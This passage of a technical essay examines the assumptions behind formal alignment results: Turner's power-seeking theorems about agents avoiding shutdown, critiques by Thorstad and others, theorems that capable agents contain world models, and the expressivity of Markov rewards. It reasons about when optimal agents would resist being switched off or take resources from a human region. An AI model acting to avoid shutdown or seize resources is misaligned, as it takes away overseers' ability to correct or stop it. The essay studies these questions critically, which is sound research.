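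A claim about power and a claim about behaviour therefore need separate assumptions. With average reward, both claims hold at a choice between two options if the options lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap and one set contains a copy of the other. A choice between shutdown and survival always meets the first condition, because an agent that is off can't reach any other state.

### Without Markov dynamics

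Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, later found that the argument doesn't need an MDP. It applies to any finite sets of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), as long as the agent maximises expected utility. The next state may depend on the whole history, and the environment may be only partly observable. Markov dynamics were therefore only a tractability assumption, which made it easier to list what the agent could bring about.

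The form of the agent's goal matters much more. In one of Turner's examples, a camera shows a two-by-two grid of black and white pixels, and the agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 first, it "dies" and its later actions no longer affect the picture, but it keeps control if it flips pixel 2 first. The share of goals that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1 depends on what the goals are about.

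Suppose a goal assigns a utility to each sequence of pictures. Death leads to a single sequence. After flipping pixel 2, the agent has 49 more choices among four pixels, which gives 4⁴⁹ (about 3 × 10²⁹) sequences. If all the sequences, including the one that follows death, have different utilities, death is optimal in only one of every 4⁴⁹ + 1 rearrangements of those utilities. With a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, survival would lead to 10¹⁹⁶ sequences.

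There are far fewer outcomes to count if the goal assigns a reward to each state and the agent maximises average reward. Suppose the final picture stays on the screen forever, so only that picture matters. Death leads to one final picture. Turner counts all 16 possible pictures as reachable for a surviving agent, which gives 16/17 as the share of rearrangements that favour survival. But every step flips exactly one pixel, so only half of the pictures can occur after 50 flips, and the share should be 8/9.

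The tendency disappears if the goal assigns a utility to each complete record of both actions and pictures. A dead agent still chooses pixels, to no effect, and each sequence of choices is now a different outcome. Such a goal might reward the agent for choosing a particular sequence of pixels after it has died. There are 4⁴⁹ records after either first move, and swapping them in pairs shows that exactly as many rearrangements favour death as favour survival.

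| What the goal is about | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Share of rearrangements favouring survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of pictures | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | All but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| States, with average reward | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Sequences of actions and pictures | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | 1/2 |

The Markov assumption combines an assumption about dynamics with the assumption that rewards depend only on states. We can drop the first without losing the result. We can also drop the second, but the effect depends on what replaces it. The tendency to survive comes from goals under which actions matter only for their effects.

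### When the state records every action

A reward for states can also be a reward for actions if the state records them. In a deterministic, time-reversible world, the present state determines every earlier one. If different actions also always have different effects, the full state determines everything the agent has done. In the pixel example, each attempted flip would leave some trace, perhaps in the computer's circuits, even after the picture had stopped changing.

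If the agent sees the whole state, its reward can depend on these traces. Each first move then leads to 4⁴⁹ distinguishable final states, and the tendency to survive disappears. If the agent sees only the picture and its goal concerns only what it sees, death again leads to one sequence of pictures and survival to 4⁴⁹, so the tendency returns. Full observability for the AI is therefore a substantive assumption here, but it removes the result, whereas the human's full observability in the off-switch game supports the result there.

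A critic who debated the theorems with Turner online turned this into an objection. Suppose an environment's state also includes a log of the agent's actions, which affects nothing else. If every state has an independent random reward, all states then have the same power. The critic argued that it would be odd if such a small addition removed an agent's reasons to survive. Turner replied that the log also introduces new reward functions, most of which depend on its contents. Reward functions from the original environment ignore the log, and among those the tendency is as strong as before. The critic answered that an ordinary security camera could serve as the log. Turner responded that a camera has nothing more to record once the agent is destroyed, while the imaginary log keeps recording the agent's choices.

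Turner's reply is correct, but it means that the count depends on how the model divides the world into states. Suppose the agent at the fork could choose among five ways of being off, each with its own error screen, and each were a separate state in the model. The agent would then face five dead ends and three rooms, and five-eighths of the orderings would favour shutdown. Turner answered a similar objection about Pac-Man by saying that nobody can choose the states at will, because the environment and the agent's design determine which situations its reward can distinguish. If so, the description of the states is another substantive assumption, an empirical one that someone would have to check for each system.

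### Chance, one-way streets and reversible moves

The same critic argued that the theorems hardly ever apply where chance plays a part, because the relabelling has to match probabilities exactly. If one action kills the agent with probability 0.7515746, and that probability appears nowhere among the options the other action leaves open, no relabelling can match them. In a version of Pac-Man with a randomly moving ghost, immediate death leads to a particular final screen, but a surviving player can't guarantee any particular one because the screen shows where the ghost is, so the relabelling fails there too.

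Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the symmetries hard to satisfy. Turner expected the theorems to nearly hold in environments that nearly have the symmetries, and sketched an argument for the case where rewards are drawn uniformly from a fixed range.

In the fork example, exact symmetry is a convenience for the claim about random rewards but a substantive assumption for the claim about every reward function. Suppose a faulty door sends the agent to the room it chose 90% of the time and to each of the other two 5% of the time, while turning left still leads to "off" for certain. With average reward and independent random rewards between 0 and 1, going right is better about 71% of the time, down from 75% without the fault. But the theorem concerned the rearrangements of *every* reward function. If the four end states have the rewards 1, 0.99, 0.98 and 0 in some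 order, the fault changes the result from 18 of the 24 orderings favouring the rooms to 18 favouring "off". Whenever one of the rooms is worth 0, the 5% chance of ending up there lowers the expected reward by more than the agent could gain by choosing the best room over "off".

Another of the critic's examples amounts to a one-way chain of five states ending in shutdown. At each of the first four, the agent can stay for good or move to the next. The first state has the most power because the agent can reach all five from it, but an agent maximising average reward stays there only if that state has the highest reward. Under four-fifths of the possible reward orderings, the agent therefore moves on to a less powerful state. At the second state the share is three-quarters, and at the third it is two-thirds.

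Turner replied that the theorem about average reward concerns where the agent ends up, and that most reward functions still keep it out of the last state. In this example, four-fifths of them do. Power and optimal behaviour diverge here because an agent that stays for now can still move on later, so the two choices don't lead to separate outcomes. Turner conceded that the paper should have explained this condition more clearly. The critic also complained, more broadly, that readers had to understand about 20 definitions to tell which environments the theorems covered.

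We also learn little from the theorems about moves that the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, then the power of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A robot that steps away from its charger therefore loses almost no power, in this sense, if it can step back. Loops can cause a further problem. An agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, and no relabelling can turn this into staying in one place. If only the less powerful option offers a loop of a certain length, the other option may have no copy of it. The results are most informative about choices that cannot be undone, and shutdown is the clearest example.

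### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition, *retargetability*. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that an agent brings about an outcome in the set A when its decision procedure has the parameter θ, which might be a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that, for every θ,

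f(A | θ) > f(B | θ) implies f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ).

The argument uses the same swap as at the fork, but it no longer requires the agent to choose the best outcome. If n different rearrangements work and their results never coincide, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. At the fork, "off" can trade places with any of the three rooms, so the ratio is three to one. The original theorem guaranteed only that right would be the best choice at least as often as left.

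Very different agents meet this condition. One that always brings about its worst outcome also avoids "off" in three-quarters of the orderings. One that picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold ends up in a room three-quarters of the time, averaged over the orderings. Optimality was therefore a tractability assumption. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always turns left regardless of its utility function, because that agent is not retargetable. It also matters that the agents choose among outcomes, because an agent that chooses its *actions* at random turns left half the time, however many rooms are on the right.

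Turner and Tadepalli also treat training as a decision procedure, with the reward function as its parameter. Researchers could test whether a training method is retargetable by changing the reward and checking whether the trained behaviour changes to match. They speculate that more powerful methods will be more retargetable. Turner has suggested that training an AI to imitate people is less retargetable, because nobody can redirect the AI just by giving it a different utility function. Designers therefore have some control over retargetability and could try to avoid it.

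A further difficulty is that training an agent on a reward may not make that reward its goal. By 2023 Turner considered the results beyond MDPs correct in their narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment. In Turner's view, rewards mostly adjust a network during training, and real policies are not optimal for them. The retargetability results do not assume optimality, but applying them to a real system still requires evidence about how its training responds to different rewards.

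### Which goals to count

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the models assume almost nothing about an AI's designers. Designers choose a reward function for a reason, so the number of bad rearrangements of it doesn't tell us how likely they are to end up with one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that a reward that creates no bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad replies, in effect, that this difficulty is what they need to argue for.

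Turner and Tadepalli's theorem makes the assumption explicit by requiring each rearrangement to stay within the set of parameters under consideration. If the designers of the agent at the fork would only use rewards that make "off" the best outcome, no swap of "off" with a room would stay within that set, so the theorem would not apply.

It isn't clear that giving simpler goals more weight fixes the counting argument. In the online debate, one defender of the theorems argued that a rearranged reward function takes only slightly longer to describe than the original, so it should be only slightly less likely. The defender withdrew this after the critic pointed out that describing the rearrangement might take a long program. If it adds 100 bits, the usual simplicity weighting makes the rearranged function 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

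Thorstad also reports the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's result that, if we assume little about designers, a wide range of agents share only a few aims: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. This is close to what Turner and colleagues prove. Thorstad concludes that stronger claims about seeking power over people would need stronger assumptions.

Thorstad also objects that the models make agents both very capable and very simple-minded. An AI able to overpower humanity would presumably reason in more sophisticated ways than a basic reinforcement learner, and might recognise reasons not to do so. Retargetability partly answers this objection, since it allows complicated decision procedures. But if an AI refused to harm people whatever goal it received, its decisions would not be retargetable towards harmful outcomes, and the theorem would not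 cover them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the model of Turner and colleagues, so their agreement could be due to an assumption they all share. The exception is an earlier model, published by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up the utility of every region over a fixed number of steps, without discounting. If the agent is indifferent to a region and could do better overall by extracting resources there, then every optimal strategy extracts some. This result doesn't require discounting or a count of reward functions, but it does require a premise about what the agent cares about.

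In their example, the regions consist of bits, and the agent can burn bits in one region for energy to improve another. It burns the bits in the human region if it gives that region less weight than others. Thorstad points out that designers would presumably choose the weights, and that if they gave the human region a high weight, the same theorems would imply that the agent moves resources into it. The low weight is therefore a substantive assumption, whereas a high weight would be a design condition.

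## The theorem that general agents contain world models: goal depth and observability

The power-seeking theorems concern what a capable agent would do under most goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent must know to be capable at many goals. It proves that if an agent performs well on every goal made of up to n sub-goals, its choices alone are enough to determine the approximate transition probabilities of its environment. The paper calls these approximate probabilities a world model. The result holds regardless of how developers trained the agent or whether they gave it an explicit model.

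Several proposals for AI safety rely on an accurate model of the world in which an AI acts, for instance to check its plans before it carries them out. People may not be able to build such a model for complicated domains. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from the AI itself, and their bound on the extracted model's error becomes tighter as the AI gets better at long tasks, which is when people would most need the check. They add that although the theorem shows the policy contains information about the world, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

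The environment in the theorem is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state and never randomises. A sub-goal is a set of states or actions that the agent has to reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or to find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

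### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot pushes a sticking door that opens on 70% of pushes. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives, without asking it for that probability. It can raise its left arm now, push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or raise its right arm now, push ten times and have it open more than k times. Raising an arm only commits the robot to one alternative. Between pushes, it can take as long as it likes to close the door and return to its place.

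| k | Chance of success, left arm (at most k openings) | Chance of success, right arm (more than k openings) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent switches from the right arm to the left when k reaches 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within 1 of the mean.

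An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative if that alternative's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. With δ = 0.1 the robot still has to switch at 7, because 35% is only about half of 65%. With δ = 0.5 it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices would give a less precise estimate.

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the outcome. Raising an arm adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. If p is the true probability and n the depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

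√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 at n = 2, which guarantees nothing because no estimate between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. The bound falls below 0.5 at n = 4 and reaches about 0.11 at n = 51, which allows 25 attempts. An agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.9 gives the same bound at n = 451. Poor performance on very long goals can therefore be as informative as good performance on shorter ones.

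The bound is weak for rare events. For p = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. A 1% event has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts, so a perfect agent answers every one of these questions as if the event were impossible. If the event is a serious accident, an agent could pass the whole test without having learned that the accident can occur.

The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth n, but only to simplify the statement. The proof uses a small set of these goals, roughly one for each value of k. They are unusual goals, such as having a door open at most six times in ten. They in effect test an agent's knowledge of the transition probabilities, so the theorem would be more surprising if competence at ordinary tasks were enough. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of tasks would work, but they leave finding them to future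 work.

### Goals for the very next step

If the robot could push only once, its choice of arm would reveal at most whether p was above or below one half. Richens and colleagues wanted to know whether agents with such shallow goals need less knowledge, or whether their proof was just too weak to reveal what the agents know. They answered this with a second theorem about *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that the next state has to satisfy. It shows that even an optimal myopic agent's choices place no limit on any transition probability.

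The proof relies on environments in which every action has the same effects. If pushing and pulling are equally likely to open the door, an agent that wants it open at the next step does equally well with either, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Every pattern of choices is optimal in such an environment, so observing the agent's choices can't rule out any value of the probability.

In this case, every assumption except goal depth holds, and the theorem's conclusion fails. Goal depth is therefore a substantive assumption, which matters for proposals to make AI safer by shortening its planning horizon.

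More time would not make up for the missing depth. The second theorem does not cover this point, but it follows from the reachability assumption. Suppose the agent's only sub-goal is to reach the garage eventually. Because every state is reachable, an agent that keeps trying every possible sequence of actions will get there with certainty, without needing any transition probabilities, even if it takes a million steps.

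However, choices between bets can substitute for goal depth. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent chooses between betting on an event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the robot is about to push the door once and must choose between betting on the door and each of ten lotteries in turn, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent prefers the door to seven of them, so its choices again give an estimate of 0.7. Nayebi proves that with K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), where δ is now an average failure rate. For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

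Repeated attempts serve the same purpose as the lotteries. The probability of "more than six openings in ten" depends on p in a known way, and a tester can get a graded scale by varying the six. With the goals that Richens and colleagues allow, that scale comes from depth. The conclusion needs the scale, and long sequences are one way to provide it.

A scale is also unnecessary if the tester can read the agent's numerical estimates as well as its choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) uses Q-values, which are an agent's estimates of the total reward to expect after each action. It extracted an accurate world model from a simulated robot arm trained on four goals, all concerning the position of its fingertip. A policy trained inside that model performed almost optimally on three tasks, and agents that did better on their goals tended to contain more accurate models. This is evidence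 that ordinary tasks can be enough, at least in a simple physical system. But the method requires access to the inside of the agent, whereas Richens and colleagues only need to observe its behavior.

### Agents that fail some goals completely

A real agent might do very well at most goals of a given depth and fail completely at a few. Because δ is the worst-case failure rate, it would then be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned transition probabilities from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps and used them to plan. They trained ten agents for each walk length. The recovery algorithm had access only to the agents' choices, not to what they had learned.

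Although every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, the algorithm recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. For questions of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 after the shortest walks and 0.034 after the longest. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This matches the rate in the theorem.

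For the agents with the longest training, asking deeper questions reduced the error from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, but going to depth 600 brought no further improvement. A likely reason is that the agents' own knowledge contained errors of about this size. A walk of 10,000 steps gives an average of only 100 trials for each of the 100 combinations of state and action.

The experiment suggests that good average performance is enough. It doesn't show whether competence leads agents to acquire world models, because Richens and colleagues built these agents with models inside them.

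Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate. The error in this version has one term that shrinks at the same 1/√n rate and another proportional to the average failure rate. So the worst-case assumption was a tractability assumption for a claim about average error. The original theorem, however, bounds the error for *every* transition, which a bound on the average cannot do. If one transition out of 2,000 causes a disaster, an agent could be entirely wrong about it and still have a very low average error.

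*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that an agent be competent everywhere, but keeps a guarantee for individual transitions. It first proves that this requirement is unrealistic when goal depth is unlimited. If an agent is suboptimal, never randomises, and acts only on the present state and its goal, then for every failure rate below 1 there is a goal deep enough that the agent exceeds it. The original theorem still holds, because it fixes the depth in advance and allows agents to use their whole history. But Richens and colleagues also remarked that, for any failure rate δ below 1, a large enough depth n yields an arbitrarily accurate model. The suboptimal agents in the new result cannot stay within any fixed δ below 1 at every depth.

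Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. If the agent's failure rate on those goals is below 1/2, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, this bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the original formula. The second term does not shrink with depth, so at δ = 0.1 the bound never falls below about 0.03.

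In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to navigate a maze of 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. It behaved erratically and often went in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test.

However, to decide which transitions pass, the test needs the true probability of each one, or a good estimate from a simulator or logged data. The original method needed only the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent is competent everywhere, but they had to assume instead that the tester knows the environment. Part of the original theorem's appeal was that it could provide a model of an environment people don't understand. Their method can't do this, though it can audit an agent's knowledge of an environment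 that people already understand.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two more assumptions: that the agent never randomises and that it sees the whole state. The proof again uses either-or goals, but now depends on which first action the agent is more likely to take.

For an agent that randomises, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that always chooses between the left and right arms by tossing a fair coin picks the better one half the time, so it achieves at least half the best possible chance of success. Its failure rate on these questions is therefore at most 1/2, even though its choices contain no information. Randomising also worsens the error bounds, as this table shows for p = 0.5 and a depth of 51.

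| Failure rate δ | Bound for agents that never randomise (Richens and colleagues) | Bound for agents that may randomise (Cifuentes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

Determinism was only a tractability assumption for agents with δ below 1/2, but whether this is also true for less reliable agents is an open question. Cifuentes attributes the limit on δ to the use of two-way choices, so questions with more alternatives might avoid it.

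Cifuentes points out that the robot doesn't need full observability, although the original proof relies on it: the robot has to get back to the door after every push, and it finds its way by seeing where it is. A robot that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it, because the environment is finite and every state is reachable. After enough wandering, it will have pushed ten times, and its chance of at most six openings is the same 35% as for a robot with perfect sight. The best possible chances are therefore unchanged, and the first movement reveals as much as before.

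The theorem thus covers an agent for which all states look the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive but explains that it is possible because the goals still refer to the real, hidden states. The blind robot succeeds if the door opened at most six times, even though it never finds out whether it did. To choose the right arm at the start, it must know the odds of the door opening.

If the goals referred to the agent's observations, the result might no longer hold. If every state produces the same observation, a goal such as "see a green light" is either certain to be met or impossible, whatever the agent does and whatever the transition probabilities are. So an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the world. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

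The proof also assumes that there is no penalty for delay. Wandering at random is optimal only because the robot loses nothing by taking a very long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the theorem false.

A small calculation, not in the paper, shows one way a time penalty can mislead a tester. Suppose the robot pushes the door twice and must choose between "it never opens" and "it opens at least once". Without a time penalty, a perfect agent prefers "it never opens" if p is below 0.29. Now suppose that closing an open door and walking back takes so long that it halves the value of success, while trying again after a failed push carries no penalty. The agent then prefers "it never opens" if p is below 0.36. If p is 0.33, a tester who ignored the delay would wrongly conclude that p was below 0.29. The agent's choice now depends on both p and how long it takes to return from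 each outcome.

Full observability guaranteed that the agent could tell when it had achieved its goal and that it could find its way back. In Cifuentes's version, hidden-state goals make the first guarantee unnecessary, and unlimited time and reachability together ensure the second. Unlike in the cases that worried Lisciandra, the other assumptions stay the same, but the proof now depends on them for more. Anyone who reads only that the theorem "extends to partial observability" could easily miss this.

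The paper's last theorem uses simpler goals. An original question about 25 pushes covers more than 33 million sequences of openings and failures, because every sequence counts towards one of the two alternatives. This made the proof more convenient, but Cifuentes needs only two sequences per question, a run of successes and a run of failures. Richens and colleagues had used such questions in their experiment. If a door opens 30% of the time, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices place p between 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that never randomise and have δ below 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

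### Goals about what the agent sees

Nayebi takes up the case Cifuentes left open, in which goals concern observations. The agent bets on whether it will see a particular event after a given series of actions. If it does well on average, it must be able to tell which bets are likely to succeed, at least where the odds are not close to even. But its bets may still reveal little about the actual probabilities.

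In Nayebi's example, a hidden coin has already landed heads, with probability r, or tails before the agent starts. The agent sees the result after its first action, and the result never changes. Every event it could bet on therefore has a probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1. If r is above one half, the best bet is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, however many steps the bet covers, so longer bets do not help distinguish these values from the agent's choices. The lotteries with known odds do help, because an agent that knows r is 0.6 prefers a lottery with a 75% chance of winning to a bet on heads, while one that knows r is 0.9 prefers the bet.

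One can use the lotteries to recover the agent's predictions about what it will see, but generally not the hidden transition probabilities behind them. In the coin example, the agent would do equally well under any mechanism that produced the same observations with the same probabilities. So when goals are defined over observations instead of hidden states, one can conclude only that the agent has a model of its experience, not of the world.

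*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies an agent that sees its present state but does not know which of several environments it is in. For example, a robot might work in two buildings with identical junctions, where the exit is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. To do well in both, it has to remember something from earlier in the journey that distinguishes them. The paper proves that the contents of its memory at the junction must then differ between the two buildings.

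Rewards in their model are discounted, which weakens this requirement for distant events. Suppose every nearly optimal policy is certain to reach the junction, and a wrong turn there reduces the reward by 1. With γ = 0.9 and a junction nine steps away, the theorem applies if the agent falls short of the best possible value by less than 0.19. If the junction is 50 steps away, the shortfall must be below 0.003. Discounting therefore limits what competence implies here as well, because an agent can ignore a distant junction and lose almost nothing.

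The robot can remember which building it is in without having a model of either building. It could know where the exit is without knowing how often the lift breaks down. To recover transition probabilities, Yamin and colleagues add special goals whose value depends on the next state, and assume that the agent's memory is good enough to predict those values. As in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, numerical values replace the long sequences of sub-goals.

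### Worlds in which some steps are final

All the either-or questions about repeated attempts require that the agent can return to where it started. The reachability assumption, which Richens and colleagues describe as standard, guarantees this. None of these papers works out what happens without this assumption, so the following argument is an inference from their proofs.

Suppose a robot faces a lever that it can pull only once. Pulling it opens a door permanently with probability p and otherwise locks the door permanently. The robot can use either hand, and the choice does not affect the odds. It sees everything and is optimal for goals of every depth. After the pull, only the robot's own actions can vary, and it controls those. So whichever hand it uses first, its chance of achieving any goal is 0, p, 1 − p or 1. If p is above one half, the robot's best choices are the same at 0.6 as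 at 0.99, so p cannot be recovered from them. Deeper goals do not help, because the lever can be pulled only once. Reachability is therefore a substantive assumption. Without it or a replacement, the theorem fails even for an optimal agent that sees everything.

A weaker assumption can be enough, though. Suppose the room also contains a fair coin that the robot can toss as often as it likes before touching the lever. A tester can now offer the robot a choice between opening the door with the lever and getting at least one head in two tosses. The coin succeeds 75% of the time, so the robot chooses it if p is 0.6 and chooses the lever if p is 0.99. With ten tosses, the tester could count any number of the 1,024 possible sequences as successes, and so measure p in steps of about 0.1%. If nobody knew the coin's odds, the original method could recover them, because the robot can repeat the tosses.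 Pulling the lever still can't be undone, so not every state is reachable from every other, but the tester can measure p as long as something in the environment is both random and repeatable and the agent can reach the lever.

Cifuentes's blind agent depends more on reachability. Suppose a room near the sticking door has a trapdoor with no way out. A robot that can see avoids that room and completes its ten pushes, but one that wanders at random may fall in before it finishes. Its chance of falling in may depend on where each push leaves it, and the agent's first choice would then reflect the trapdoor's position as well as the odds that the door sticks.

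Permanent shutdown violates the reachability assumption, because no action leads from "off" to any other state. So neither the original theorem nor Cifuentes's version covers the shutdown problem, or any other environment where an AI can be permanently switched off or do irreparable damage. To learn what such an AI's choices imply about an irreversible step, a tester would have to offer it goals that make it choose between that step and something repeatable.

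## Whether a Markov reward with a discount factor can express a goal

The world-model theorem described goals as sequences of sub-goals. Most other alignment proofs write a goal as a discounted sum of Markov rewards, often without comment. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the idea behind this practice as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

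Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that researchers have valued Markov rewards mainly because standard planning and learning algorithms can use them, and much less for the range of goals they can express. Using a Markov reward is only a tractability assumption if Markov rewards can express every goal. Otherwise, a theorem that uses one to represent what a human wants covers only some of the things a human might want.

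### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that doesn't mention reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. Either ranking may be partial. A Markov reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies, and no others, earn the highest possible total reward from the start state. It expresses a ranking if the totals follow the same order. The paper proves that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

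One of their examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction. In a small version, a robot passes junctions A and B in turn, forever, and can turn left or right at each. Its owner accepts either direction, as long as the robot turns the same way at both. Let a(L) be the total discounted reward the robot collects at A if it always turns left there, and define a(R), b(L) and b(R) in the same way.

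| Turn at A | Turn at B | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | a(L) + b(L) | Yes |
| Right | Right | a(R) + b(R) | Yes |
| Left | Right | a(L) + b(R) | No |
| Right | Left | a(R) + b(L) | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to the same number as the totals for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, M, the other two must also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M and are optimal too. We also can't make both acceptable policies better than both of the others by letting their totals differ, because the sums must still match. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the robot has to turn a different way at each junction, and show that changing the discount factor or where the turns lead would not help.

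Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. Nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of sets that Markov rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

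A task defined as a single acceptable policy is easy to express, since the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the robot does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore treats this definition as too weak. In a complex environment, training seldom finds the best policy, so a reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. The paper defines a task as a ranking of all policies, which is much harder to express.

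### What counts as a state

The robot's owner can solve the problem by adding the robot's last turn to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot repeats that turn. This reward is Markov in the larger state. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always turns the same way receives 0 at the first junction and 1 at every later one, for a discounted total of 9. A robot that turns left at A and right at B never repeats a turn and receives 0. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing states resolves the original counterexample.

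Engineers often add this kind of memory with a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that mines gold or platinum and gets a reward when it brings the metal to a marketplace. The reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the agent collected. Standard reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, and the paper extends them to do so.

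If the state contains the entire history, the Markov assumption excludes no reward, because any reward that depends on history then depends only on the state. Whether the assumption restricts a theorem therefore depends on what its states include. Storing the complete history in the state is rarely practical, though. With two possible turns at each step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps, and the agent never encounters the same state twice.

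Adding memory can also make other theorems inapplicable. If no state recurs, the environment violates the reachability assumption of the world-model theorem. A full record of actions can also remove the tendency to survive in the power-seeking theorems. Remembering only the last turn preserves reachability, since the robot can always return to any combination of junction and last turn. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes a similar but more general approach, which starts with preferences that depend on the full history and then reduces that history to a smaller state.

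### The axiom behind the discount factor

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start with preferences between histories, and between lotteries that have histories as prizes. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
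- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms guarantee that each history has a utility and that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. They allow the utility of a step to depend on everything that came before it, so they don't yield a Markov reward or a discount factor. Both come from a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. It concerns what happens when we add the same step, t, to the beginning of two histories, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires that

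u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The extra step must shrink every difference in utility by the same factor. Bowling and colleagues express this as a choice between lotteries. With γ(t) = 0.5, the person must be indifferent between the following two:

- a 2/3 chance of A after the extra step and a 1/3 chance of B without it;
- a 2/3 chance of B after the extra step and a 1/3 chance of A without it.

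If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and the step itself is worth nothing, both lotteries have an expected utility of about 4.67. To derive the reward, let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. The equation becomes

u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

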